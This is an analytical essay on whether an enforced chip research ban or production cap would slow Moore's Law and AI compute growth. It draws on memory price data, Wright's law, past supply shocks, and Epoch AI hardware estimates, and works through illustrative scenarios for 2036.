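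But the newest nodes now depend on one kind of customer, the buyers of AI chips. Investors have begun to doubt whether companies that borrow heavily to build AI data centres will earn enough to repay their debts. If AI spending fell sharply, chipmakers would have half-empty fabs and little reason to build the next ones. A strict training cap could have a similar effect by removing some of the customers who pay for chip research, even though it would not forbid the research itself. How much it slowed Moore's Law would depend on how many chips companies still wanted for running existing models.

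### When prices go up instead of down

In 2026, demand reversed the long decline in the price of DRAM, the memory that computers work from. The price had fallen by as much as 30 to 35 percent a year for several decades, according to McKinsey's *Moore's law*. Contract prices then rose by about 80 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 40 percent in the third, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*. Together, these increases multiplied prices by about 2.5 in six months, enough to cancel more than two years of the earlier decline.

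AI companies wanted more memory than makers could supply, and the makers gave priority to the high-bandwidth memory used in AI processors. That left less capacity for ordinary DRAM, although the makers still knew how to produce it cheaply. Nvidia is reportedly considering a version of its next large processor with memory stacks of 8 layers instead of 12. Each processor would have a third less memory, but the same memory supply would be enough for 50 percent more processors.

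When prices rise, spending on AI hardware can grow much faster than the amount of hardware bought. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that the big cloud companies would increase their capital spending by 98 percent in 2026 and another 50 percent in 2027, with memory taking 47 percent of that spending in the first year and 68 percent in the second. For every $100 they spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026, including $105 on things other than memory, and $297 in 2027, including only $95 on other things. All the growth in 2027 would therefore go to memory, and spending on processors, buildings and everything else would fall by about 9 percent.

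Rents for AI chips have also gone up. Between January and late October 2026, rents rose by 160 percent for Nvidia's H200 and 120 percent for its B200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Rents for the H100, first sold in 2022, rose by 35 percent, so a dollar bought about a quarter less computing on the same chip. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

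The market is volatile and the data are patchy. The Korean report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) says renting an H100 cost $3.28 an hour in early September, up from $2.69 a month before. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that by mid-October one index of actual transactions was at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The exact increase depends on the measure, but a four-year-old chip would normally have become much cheaper.

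When chips are scarce, customers can gain little from a better one. The Korean report gives a B200's rent as $6.75 an hour, 2.1 times that of an H100. The B200 performs about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second, so on this measure a customer who rents one gets only about 10 percent more computing per dollar, and most of the improvement goes to the chip's owner. Price changes are therefore poor evidence of whether chips are still improving or whether a new node was cheap to make.

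The shortage will probably ease as manufacturers add capacity. In November, TrendForce forecast that ordinary DRAM prices would rise by 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter of 2027 and by no more than 5 percent in each of the last two quarters, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* reports a later forecast that prices will fall in 2028 as supply grows and server orders slow. Under a production cap, manufacturers could not end a shortage by building more fabs.

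## Is progress driven by research, by production or by time?

A research ban would stop Moore's Law only if research drives the improvement in chips. If chips improve mostly because factories gain experience making them, a production cap would slow progress more. Some people think computing improves with time, regardless of research or production. If they are right, neither measure would have much effect.

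### Progress by the calendar

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, using 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. Chips were the fifth technology to continue the trend, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, transistors took over. Kurzweil expected a new technology to take over in a similar way when flat chips reached their limit, by 2019.

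In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil added that the curve is smooth for 110 years and shows no effect of the Great Depression, the world wars or the Cold War. On this view, a treaty banning chip research looks hopeless, because it seems a smaller disturbance than a world war.

Other data show a much less regular history. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus estimates that computing improved by only about 3 percent a year before the 1940s, roughly as fast as the rest of the economy. Progress sped up in about 1944, and in the decade after 1945 the cost of computing halved every year and a half. Between 1975 and 1985 it took 3.2 years to halve, and in the following decade only 11 months. Nordhaus warns that the figures from before 1945 may contain large errors, but in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, Moravec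 (1998) also found that progress accelerated with wartime electronic computers.

The Second World War made the trend steeper, because governments paid for electronic computers to break codes and calculate the paths of shells. It is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if governments tried to hold computing back. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Branwen makes the same point about the later period, when nobody attacked the trend, states subsidised it, and the main chipmaking countries had no major wars at home. We would have better evidence that Moore's Law is robust if it had survived a nuclear war, or the kind of legal attack that file-sharing survived.

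The trend has also fallen behind Kurzweil's schedule. In 2009 Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2019. *Halfway to the Singularity* points out that, by Kurzweil's own data, $1,000 still bought only about a hundredth of that in 2023. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that even counting new types of chip and cloud computing, the cost of computation was still falling rapidly but had fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s.

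Kurzweil does offer a cause for the trend, which is that better computers help people to build better computers. The *Singularity is Near Appendix* puts this into two equations, where V is the speed of computation and W is the world's knowledge:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so W = W₀ × exp(c₁c₂t).

Time appears in the result, but the growth rate depends on c₁ and c₂. The first measures how well people turn knowledge into faster computers, and the second measures how well they use computers to gain knowledge. A research ban would try to reduce both. If it cut c₁ to a tenth, the growth rate would also fall to a tenth. Kurzweil's model therefore doesn't imply that progress would survive a ban that everyone obeyed. His history is more useful for deciding how to write the ban, because a law that covered only silicon transistors would miss whatever replaced them.

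### Learning by making

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell in a regular way as a factory built more of them. Wright's law puts this as

cost = B × x⁻ʷ,

where x is the total number of units made so far and B and w are constants. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2⁻ʷ. If w is 0.32, for example, every doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent. The time-based alternative, a generalised Moore's Law, is

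cost = B × exp(−mt),

where t is the year and m is another constant. Under this law the cost falls at the same rate however much anyone produces.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared these and other laws on 62 technologies, including transistors, computer memory, aluminium and beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. They fitted each law to the data up to a past year, then checked its forecasts against what happened next. Wright's law made the best forecasts, but the time-based law was nearly as good. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between the laws.

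A third law in the comparison, based only on annual production, did worse over short periods. This suggests that both accumulated experience and the savings from running a large factory matter.

Wright's law and the time-based law performed so similarly because the production of most technologies grows exponentially. If x = A × exp(gt), we can solve for t and put the result into the time-based law. This gives

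cost = B × (x/A)^(−m/g),

which is Wright's law with w = m/g. Suppose total output doubles every two years and the cost halves every two years. One analyst can say that the cost halves every two years, another that it halves with every doubling of output, and both will fit the data perfectly. Across the 62 technologies, the measured values of w were close to m/g.

Wright's law and the time-based law make different predictions only when output stops growing at a steady rate. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain too few such cases to tell the two laws apart. A production cap would create one. If annual output stayed constant, each doubling of total output would take twice as long as the one before, so under Wright's law the cost would fall more and more slowly. Under the time-based law, it would keep falling at the same rate.

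Wright's law is also difficult to use for setting policy because high output can be a result of falling costs as well as a cause, since lower costs attract more buyers. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, avoided much of this problem by studying American war production, where the armed forces ordered what the fighting required rather than what had become cheap. Orders also rose and fell sharply. Ford's output of M-20 armoured cars peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and was far lower by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

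Lafond and colleagues attribute the fall in costs about equally to experience and to the passage of time, based on data on more than 500 military products and 152 monthly series on labour. "Time" includes everything that did not depend on making the product itself, such as better tools from other industries. "Experience" may include research too, since a company that makes more of something has more reason to study how to make it better. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of a chemical company in which costs followed experience most closely for products that had their own research projects.

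Learning by making also seems to carry over poorly from one generation of chips to the next. Lafond and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Irwin and Klenow, who found that experience with one generation of memory chip helped with the following one in only two of seven cases. More recently, GlobalFoundries gave up its 7 nm process in 2018 but kept its fabs running. Its engineers presumably learned a great deal about 12 nm chips from making millions of wafers, but seven years later 12 nm was still the company's most advanced process.

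### A forecast that became a target

Chipmakers have tried to make Moore's Law come true. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) describes the law as a tool that Moore designed to spur engineers, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could keep up the pace only if other companies developed the materials and machines in time, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law across the industry and helped set up its official roadmaps. Moore agreed that the law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", according to Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

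The roadmaps were detailed. The National Research Council's *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004) describes workshops that American chipmakers held between June 1987 and March 1988 to plan the work of SEMATECH, a research consortium they ran with government money. For chips with features of 0.5 micrometres, participants called for defect rates 100 times lower and listed specific wiring methods to develop. The industry association published national roadmaps in 1992, 1994 and 1997, each looking 15 years ahead. By the 2001 edition of the international roadmap (ITRS 2001), experts from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan had joined.

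Without a shared timetable, a company that makes lenses or chemicals might finish years too early and earn nothing, or too late and hold up everyone else. A new node arrived about every three years from the 1970s to the mid-1990s, and about every two years after that. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, links the faster fall in chip prices in those years to the institutions the industry had built. If better planning can shorten the interval between nodes by a third, the pace of Moore's Law depends at least partly on human decisions.

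The roadmaps' influence is easy to overstate. The 2005 edition forecast a return to a three-year cycle, but Intel kept to roughly two years until 2014, probably to stay ahead of its rivals. Mollick (2006) accepts that companies turned the law's predictions into production goals but doubts that the industry followed the law as closely as people say. Kurzweil rejects industry expectations as the main explanation, with some justification, since computers improved quickly before 1965 without any roadmap for chips, although those earlier improvements also came from research.

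A target also can't make a node affordable. The last international roadmap appeared in 2016, when few companies were left to coordinate and new nodes were already arriving late. Density had kept growing until then partly because companies employed many more researchers for each doubling. If progress came mainly from production experience or the passage of time, companies would have had little reason to pay for the extra researchers.

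### The Thai floods

The best-documented interruption to a trend of this kind came in 2011, when floods in Thailand damaged factories that helped make nearly half of the world's hard drives. Backblaze's *Farming Hard Drives* reports that the price of one 3-terabyte model rose from $129 to $349 in two weeks. Backblaze is an online backup company that buys drives in bulk, and its employees and their friends and relatives bought external drives in shops so that it could use the drives inside.

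In September 2011 Backblaze paid 4.4 cents per gigabyte, its lowest price yet. Two years later, it reported that its cost had since risen as high as 6.4 cents and had only just returned to the old level. Industry experts had expected the market to recover in three months to a year.

Branwen sees this as evidence that progress is fragile. Prices did not return to their old trend when the factories reopened, even though researchers at the drive companies had presumably kept working during the floods and the delayed improvements might have arrived all at once. In August 2012 a dollar bought 20 gigabytes. Branwen assumed that the old rate of improvement would resume, with no catch-up, and predicted 79 gigabytes for August 2014, but the actual figure was 33.

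That prediction assumed prices normally halve every year, which was too optimistic. Backblaze's cost per gigabyte fell by only 45 percent in the two years before the floods. At that rate, 20 gigabytes per dollar would have become 36 by August 2014, close to the actual 33. Drives seem to have lost about two years of progress and then improved at almost the old rate for a while.

Hard drives improved more slowly later. The table uses Branwen's report of Backblaze's prices for the first two periods and Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* for the third.

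| Period | Total fall in cost per gigabyte | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2009 to January 2011 | 45% | 26% |
| January 2015 to January 2017 | 26% | 14% |
| 2017 to November 2022 | 56% | about 14% |

If the cost per gigabyte had kept falling by 26 percent a year after September 2011, Backblaze would have paid about 0.16 cents in November 2022. It actually paid 1.44 cents, nine times as much. A two-year delay explains a factor of only 1.8. The rest comes from slower improvement in later years, which a flood in 2011 is unlikely to have caused.

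The later slowdown has better explanations. Drive makers were approaching the limits of how densely they could record data on a magnetic disk, so they increasingly added disks to each drive. Buyers were also moving to tablets and to laptops with flash memory, so the consumer market for drives was shrinking and makers had less reason to invest.

Mergers probably also kept prices up. Western Digital and Seagate had each agreed to buy a rival in the spring of 2011, months before the worst of the floods, and only three makers were left after the mergers. Drive shipments recovered by September 2012, but Backblaze did not get its old price again for another year. Part of that delay came from its move to larger drives, which cost more per gigabyte at first. The rest of the delay suggests that the remaining companies were slow to cut prices.

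The floods are therefore better evidence about markets than about the causes of technical progress. A temporary shortage raises prices without making drives harder to manufacture. Wright's law does not predict a two-year setback either, because the factories lost only a few months of output, a small fraction of all the drives ever made.

### Other shortages

Very small accidents at chip factories can cause shortages. In December 2010, a 0.07-second voltage dip at a Toshiba plant cut the world's flash memory output for the quarter by an estimated 7.5 percent. Such cases show only that production is fragile, though Branwen cites them as further evidence that progress is fragile too. Flash makers continued to increase the density of their chips for years afterwards.

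In July 1993 an explosion and fire at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan cut off most of the world's supply of a resin used to package memory chips. The open-market price of memory rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte in about four weeks. The industry found plenty of substitutes for the resin within a week, but a memory shortage had begun to develop before the fire, and other causes prolonged it until the end of 1995. Then chipmakers opened new fabs, and in 1996 the price fell by well over half. This looks like the catch-up that never came for hard drives. Memory makers had more competitors and a growing market, so they had more reason to build new factories and undercut each other.

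The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 is the most relevant of these cases because it affected so much of the industry. Demand for electronics rose during the pandemic, and carmakers that had cancelled their chip orders found no capacity left when they wanted chips again. They had to halt production lines for lack of cheap chips, mostly made on old nodes. But research continued, and TSMC began making 5 nm chips in 2020 and 3 nm chips at the end of 2022.

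All these shocks interrupted production but mostly did not affect research, so they are better evidence about a production cap than about a research ban. They are limited evidence even about a cap, because companies expected the shortages to end and so had a reason to keep investing. A permanent cap would remove much of that reason.

### What a ban and a cap would do

The table gives what each explanation predicts if governments enforce the measure everywhere.

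| Main cause of progress | Under a research ban | Under a production cap |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Little change | Little change |
| Production experience | Costs keep falling as output grows | Costs fall more and more slowly |
| Research | Improvement ends after some last savings | Improvement continues while companies can pay for research |

The evidence for time as an independent cause is weak. Progress in computing has sped up and slowed down too often, usually for reasons historians can identify, such as a war or the end of Dennard scaling. Lafond and colleagues found that about half of the wartime savings came with time. But a research ban would prevent chipmakers from lawfully using new ideas from other industries to develop better processes, so that source of progress would mostly disappear too.

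Production experience matters within a node, and a research ban would probably permit routine work on defects, but the savings from that work are limited. If 80 percent of the chips on a wafer already work, eliminating every defect would yield only a quarter more working chips. Wright's law has held for chips for so long because the industry kept introducing new generations, each with its own research, while total output grew. Under a ban, this relationship between output and cost would probably break down, and extrapolating it would overestimate progress.

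A production cap would have a less certain effect. Experience would accumulate more slowly, and companies would have less reason to improve their factories. The economist Ethan Ilzetzki found that American aircraft plants raised their productivity most when orders surged and they were already short of capacity. Those plants could deliver more aircraft by improving their methods, but a chipmaker at its legal limit could not sell more chips. It could still earn more by making each chip better, unless the cap counted computing power instead of chips. Its research spending would depend on its profits, which high prices might sustain.

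## What would hardware trends look like in each case?

An observer would need to know how fast chips had been improving to notice that a law had slowed their progress. Epoch AI has the best measurements for AI processors. The table gives its estimates for late 2026, with 90 percent confidence intervals in brackets where available.

| Measure | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, since the early 2010s | 32% | 2.5 years |
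| Computing per dollar, 2023 to 2025 | 49% (36–66%) | 1.7 years (1.4–2.3) |
| Computing per watt | 29–40% | 2–2.7 years |
| Computing power sold each quarter, since 2024 | 150% | 9 months |
| All AI chips ever sold, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 160% | about 9 months |

Price-performance improves in bursts. Epoch AI found that the computing power a dollar buys grew 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the B200 and B300. A trend based on three years of data with one jump is unreliable, so the slower long-run rate in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* is probably a better guide to the next decade.

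The efficiency figures are not quite consistent. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years. The newer overview also gives an annual improvement of 40 percent, but its doubling time is 2.7 years, which corresponds to 29 percent a year. In the overview's own example, the B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a doubling every two and a half years.

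Total computing power grows much faster than either. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the amount sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents around the start of 2026, drawing over 10 gigawatts, not counting the overheads of servers and buildings. These figures count chips sold, including some not yet installed and some that have already failed. Retired chips barely affect the total at this pace, because if sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the last two years account for 84 percent of everything ever sold.

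### Where the gains come from

Most of the growth in computing power comes from buying more chips. By Epoch AI's quarterly figures, spending on AI chips rose from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, while computing per dollar rose about 2.5-fold:

16 (spending) × 2.5 (computing per dollar) = 40.

That is 5.3 doublings, and larger purchases account for four of them. The data for some smaller chipmakers begin only in 2024, so the true share is slightly lower.

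Smaller transistors explain little even of the remaining 2.5-fold gain. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and its B200 has 208 billion, but TSMC makes both on versions of its 5 nm process. The B200 has more mainly because it contains two large pieces of silicon instead of one. It performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second, almost exactly in proportion to its transistor count. A B200 cost about $37,000 in 2025 and an H100 about $26,000, so buyers got 2.6 times the transistors for 1.4 times the price. Since the manufacturing process had barely changed, much of that improvement in transistors per dollar probably came from Nvidia's pricing.

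Specialised design has contributed more over the long run. Epoch AI found that raw operations per second on graphics processors rose by about 20 percent a year, and that circuits for multiplying matrices and shorter number formats added further gains. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, measured growth of 36 percent a year in 16-bit arithmetic. Over ten years, growth of 20 percent a year multiplies performance by about 6, and growth of 36 percent by about 22. The measured rate also depends on which chips are sampled. Del Sozzo and colleagues, cited in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, studied Nvidia's data-centre chips and found a doubling time of only 1.43 years.

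AI chips have gained speed by computing with shorter numbers, but Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which makes a chip roughly 8 times as fast. Spread over ten years, that speedup alone would add about 23 percent a year.

Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits it works with to exclude this effect from its 49 percent figure, but some of the effect remains. Halving the bits normally doubles a chip's speed, but Nvidia designed the B300 to do 4-bit arithmetic about three times as fast as 8-bit. The B300 costs about $6,000 more than the B200 and is no faster in 8-bit arithmetic. If the B300 is rated by its 8-bit speed, the average dollar in late 2025 bought 2.1 times as much computing as in early 2023, not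 2.5 times. That reduces annual growth between those dates from about 40 percent to 30 percent, close to the long-run trend.

### Six illustrations for 2036

Total computing power cannot keep growing at this rate for ten years, even without a law to stop it. If the amount of computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and computing per dollar grows 1.49-fold, spending must grow by about 68 percent a year. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025. After ten years of such growth, they would be spending 177 times as much, or $35 trillion a year, which is more than a quarter of current world output.

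The six cases below are therefore illustrations, not forecasts, and their assumptions are simple. Spending on AI chips grows by 15 percent a year, quadrupling in a decade, unless otherwise stated. Each chip lasts five years. The world has 45 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026, including 30 million bought that year. These round numbers fit Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which forecasts 23 million from Nvidia in 2026 and reports that Google's chips provided 2 million in the third quarter alone.

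Suppose first that current trends continue. If computing per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, it doubles four times in ten years:

2^(10/2.5) = 2⁴ = 16.

The result depends heavily on the trend chosen. Growth of 49 percent a year would give a factor of 54, with a confidence interval of 22 to 159. The slower trend gives a factor of 16, so sales in 2036 would be 30 million × 4 × 16, or about 1.9 billion H100 equivalents. Sales over the five years ending in 2036 would total about 5 billion, roughly 110 times today's stock. If imec's roadmap is right, density would grow only about 2.5-fold, so most of the 16-fold gain would have to come from better designs, cheaper manufacturing or lower profit margins.

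Under physical saturation, improvement slows without stopping. Suppose each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The first takes 2.5 years and the second takes five, which leaves 2.5 years of a doubling that would need ten:

2 × 2 × 2^0.25 ≈ 4.8.

In that case, computing costs about 79 percent less in 2036 than in 2026. The world still accumulates 1.9 billion H100 equivalents, because buyers keep spending more.

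In an economic stall, engineers could continue but investors stop paying. Suppose AI spending falls by half in 2027 and never recovers, and computing per dollar doubles only every five years because chipmakers delay new nodes. Computing per dollar still rises fourfold, nearly as much as under saturation, but the stock reaches only about 230 million, less than an eighth of the saturation figure. A milder stall could happen without a crash. Epoch AI argues that as projects get larger, companies will wait longer for data centres and fabs and expand in steps, deciding after each one whether to continue. A gigawatt data centre already takes about two years to build.

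A worldwide research ban that allowed production would leave mainly the savings from experience. Suppose cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, as Wright's law might predict, and that the leading-edge fabs triple their cumulative output of all chips in ten years. The cost becomes

0.8^(log₂ 3) = 0.8^1.58 ≈ 0.70

of what it was, a fall of 30 percent. Counting only AI chips, cumulative output would rise about 20-fold and the same formula would give a fall of 62 percent. That looks too optimistic, because a fab can save only so much by eliminating defects.

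The price could fall much further than the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the components of the AI chips sold by four large designers cost about $53 billion in 2025, so buyers paid roughly three and a half times as much as the chips cost to make. (The difference also pays for research and software.) If no company could lawfully make a better chip, rivals would catch up with Nvidia's existing ones and compete on price. If competition reduced the price to one and a half times the cost, it would fall to

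0.70 × 1.5/3.5 = 0.30

of its old level. A dollar would buy 3.3 times as much computing after ten years in which nobody had improved a chip.

Even without that price war, fabs under a research ban could sell enough chips of existing designs to raise the stock to about 630 million, 14 times today's. Efficiency would not improve, so at the B300's level, and with the usual doubling for overheads, those chips would need about 700 gigawatts, a fifth of the world's present average electricity use. If current trends continued instead, the stock would provide eight times as much computing with about 520 gigawatts. Power companies may be unable to meet either demand, but under the ban the power supply would run out with far less computing.

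With a worldwide production cap, the stock stops growing once old chips retire as fast as new ones arrive:

installed stock = yearly output × chip lifetime = 30 million × 5 = 150 million.

The stock would reach that level in about four years and stay there. If chips lasted seven years, it would settle at 210 million. These figures assume the cap counts computing power. If it counts chips instead, and chip speed doubles every 2.3 years, the stock in 2036 would be about 1.8 billion, nearly as much as under physical saturation. Companies could also put more silicon into each package and call it one chip, as Nvidia already does with two pieces.

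Prices would rise under a cap on computing power. If buyers still wanted to spend four times as much, but on a fixed quantity, the price per unit would quadruple. If production costs fell by three-quarters over the same period, the ratio of price to cost would rise from 3.5 to about 56. Governments would probably tax these profits or auction the right to produce, and companies would have a lot to gain from cheating.

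Finally, suppose China ignores a ban that everyone else obeys. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, including chips it rents abroad, and warns that the figure is reliable only to within a factor of ten. Nvidia's best chip is about seven times as fast as Huawei's. If Huawei doubled its speed every 2.5 years while Nvidia stood still, it would catch up in

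2.5 × log₂ 7 ≈ 7 years,

around the end of 2033. If it stays only three or four years behind, as Epoch AI expects, it would match Nvidia's 2026 chips by about 2030.

China would take longer to lead in manufacturing and in total computing power. SMIC's transistor density is about half of TSMC's, and if it grew by 5 percent a year, the rate on Huawei's roadmap to 2030, SMIC would need 14 years to catch up. If Huawei's sales grew as fast as world sales would under current trends, China would add about 150 million H100 equivalents by 2036, compared with 630 million elsewhere, and would start to outsell the rest of the world in about 2041. The other countries would see this coming for years, so the ban would probably collapse before China took the lead.

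The table compares 2036 with 2026. The density figures for the saturation, stall and cap cases are guesses that assume chipmakers will take until 2036 to get about as far as imec expects by 2031.

| Case | Density | Cost per operation | Efficiency | Stock in 2036 (million H100 equivalents) | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends continue | × 2.5 | −94% | × 16 | 5,000 | TSMC and Nvidia |
| Physical saturation | × 1.5 | −79% | × 5 | 1,900 | The same, by a shrinking margin |
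| Economic stall | × 1.5 | −75% | × 4 | 230 | Companies that can still fund research |
| Research ban | × 1 | −30%, price perhaps −70% | × 1 | 630 | Today's leaders, until others match them |
| Production cap | × 1.5 | −75%, price up fourfold | × 4 | 150 | Companies with a production quota |
| Ban that China ignores | × 1, in China × 1.6 | −30%, in China −94% | × 1, in China × 16 | 780, including 150 in China | China in chip speed by about 2033 |

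A research ban would hold back the chips themselves the most, but a production cap would leave the world with less than a quarter as much computing power. Investors could have almost as large an effect as the cap without any law, as in the stall.

### How to tell a ban from a technical limit

If governments everywhere enforced a ban on chip research from a set date, work on logic, memory and lithography would all stop at about the same time. Technical limits have taken effect one by one, first on clock speeds, then on the cost of a transistor and later on the size of memory cells, while logic density is still rising. A slowdown in one measure is therefore weak evidence of a ban, but a simultaneous halt in all of them would be hard to explain any other way. If a ban covered only AI processors, phone chips would keep improving while AI processors did not.

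Research spending should help separate the causes sooner than sales would. When physics makes progress harder, companies hire more researchers for smaller gains, as they have done since the 1970s. Under a ban, spending on new processes would collapse while companies were still making good profits. In an economic stall, profits would fall first and research budgets would follow. A rush of orders before a ban took effect could be another sign, like China's purchases of chipmaking tools and memory before new export controls.

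A ban would show up only slowly in sales data. If computing per dollar stopped improving altogether, after 18 months it would be behind the long-run trend by a factor of about 1.5, which is hard to distinguish from the flat period before mid-2024. After three years the factor would be 2.3, too large for an ordinary gap between generations. Epoch AI already faces this problem. It has found signs that growth in computing power sold has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin. Nvidia had reported no Rubin sales by July.

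The ratio of price to cost would distinguish some of the cases better than price alone. The ratio should fall under a research ban, as rivals match the best lawful chip, and fall even faster in a stall, when half-empty fabs compete for customers. Under a cap it should rise and stay high. But looking only at 2026 prices would be misleading. Memory prices soared that year with no limit on production, and the analyst Dylan Patel argued in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier. Suppliers are responding by expanding, with ASML raising its output of EUV machines by almost half this year, whereas nobody would build a fab to exploit high prices under a cap.

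A cap would also make the world's chips older. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the average AI chip is about one year old. Under a cap, the average age would settle at two and a half years if chips last five years. Owners might also repair chips they would once have thrown away, which would make the stock older still and slightly larger than the cap implied. Epoch AI found that a Nvidia chip generation usually falls below half of Nvidia's total computing power about four years after its launch. If a generation still held most of the total after six or seven years, something would be keeping new chips out, which could be a cap or a research ban that prevented a new generation from appearing.

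### Countries and catch-up

Physical limits are the same in every country, so a growing gap between countries suggests a political or economic cause. Such gaps already exist without a ban. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, and that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one.

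A shrinking gap between TSMC and SMIC is harder to interpret. The gap would close if TSMC obeyed a ban that SMIC ignored, but it could also close if TSMC reached a physical limit and SMIC kept improving until it reached the same one. The two cases would look alike for years, until SMIC caught up. It could then surpass TSMC's best chips only if the limit had been legal. An observer could find out sooner by checking whether TSMC's engineers were still trying to improve its chips.

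If governments lifted a research ban, chipmakers could start using ideas that had built up during it. After five years without improvement, they would be a factor of four behind a trend of doubling every 2.5 years. They might recover part of that quickly, for example by adopting lithography machines that ASML had already designed. Lifting a ban could not produce such a jump if the obstacle were physical, so rapid catch-up would be strong evidence that physics had not been the main obstacle. It would not prove that the ban had been, because progress would also speed up after an economic stall if buyers returned.

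If chip progress did not catch up after a ban ended, that would be weaker evidence about the cause of the slowdown than a catch-up would be. Engineers might have retired, suppliers might have closed, and investors might refuse to pay for new fabs because they feared another ban.

### Measures that could mislead

The choice of measure can make progress appear to slow or hide a real slowdown. In the year to mid-2026, the peak 8-bit speed of all AI chips sold rose 2.6-fold, but their estimated capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold, with a 90 percent range of 4.2 to 5.1. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's figures, explains that the second measure depends on memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. By that measure, one GB300 (the version of the B300 in Nvidia's largest systems) does the work of eight H200s. That comparison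 comes from a model of the hardware, and in a test running the AI model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted speed.

Some of these gains come from arranging existing technology better, so a ban on new transistors that left system design alone might hardly show in this measure for several years. Growth in this measure will probably slow even if nobody passes a law. Epoch AI expects the capacity of each Nvidia processor to rise only 2.2-fold from the GB300 to the Rubin generation, which would look like a sudden break to an observer who treated the eightfold gain as normal. Chip designers also can't shorten numbers far below 4 bits, and the end of the gains from doing so could look like a break too.

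A ban would be hardest to detect if it began when chips were already close to their limits. In the saturation case above, computing per dollar grows by only about 7 percent a year by 2036. Under the research ban it grows by 3.6 percent, or by about 13 percent if profit margins also shrink, in which case progress would look faster under the ban. Epoch AI's current estimate of annual growth is uncertain by 13 percentage points in one direction and 17 in the other, far more than the difference between 3.6 and 7. Price data alone could not distinguish the two cases for many years, so an observer would have to find out whether companies were still building and testing new kinds of transistor.

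## How much would slower hardware slow AI?

If chips stopped improving today, AI training would lose between a tenth and a quarter of its growth. The share depends mostly on whether researchers could keep finding better algorithms without using more and more computing power. A freeze would matter more in the 2030s, when companies can no longer raise their spending as fast as they do now.

### Three sources of growth

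Developers make AI models more capable in three ways. They spend more on each training run, buy chips that do more operations per dollar, and improve the software (algorithms and training data) so that a model reaches the same level with fewer operations. Researchers multiply spending, operations per dollar and software efficiency to get effective compute. If a run uses ten times as many operations and its software is twice as efficient, it has 20 times the effective compute.

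Epoch AI estimates that leading language models take five times as many training operations each year and that training costs rise 3.5-fold. Its figure for chips is a gain of 49 percent a year since 2023. The numbers roughly agree, since 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2. Because the factors multiply, we have to work out the share that comes from chips in logarithms:

share from chips = log 1.49 ÷ log(3.5 × 1.49 × software progress).

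Software progress is the least certain of the three, so the table tries several rates.

| Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute | Growth after a chip freeze | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 5.2 | × 3.5 | 24% |
| × 3 | × 16 | × 10.5 | 15% |
| × 10 | × 52 | × 35 | 10% |
| × 60 | × 313 | × 210 | 7% |

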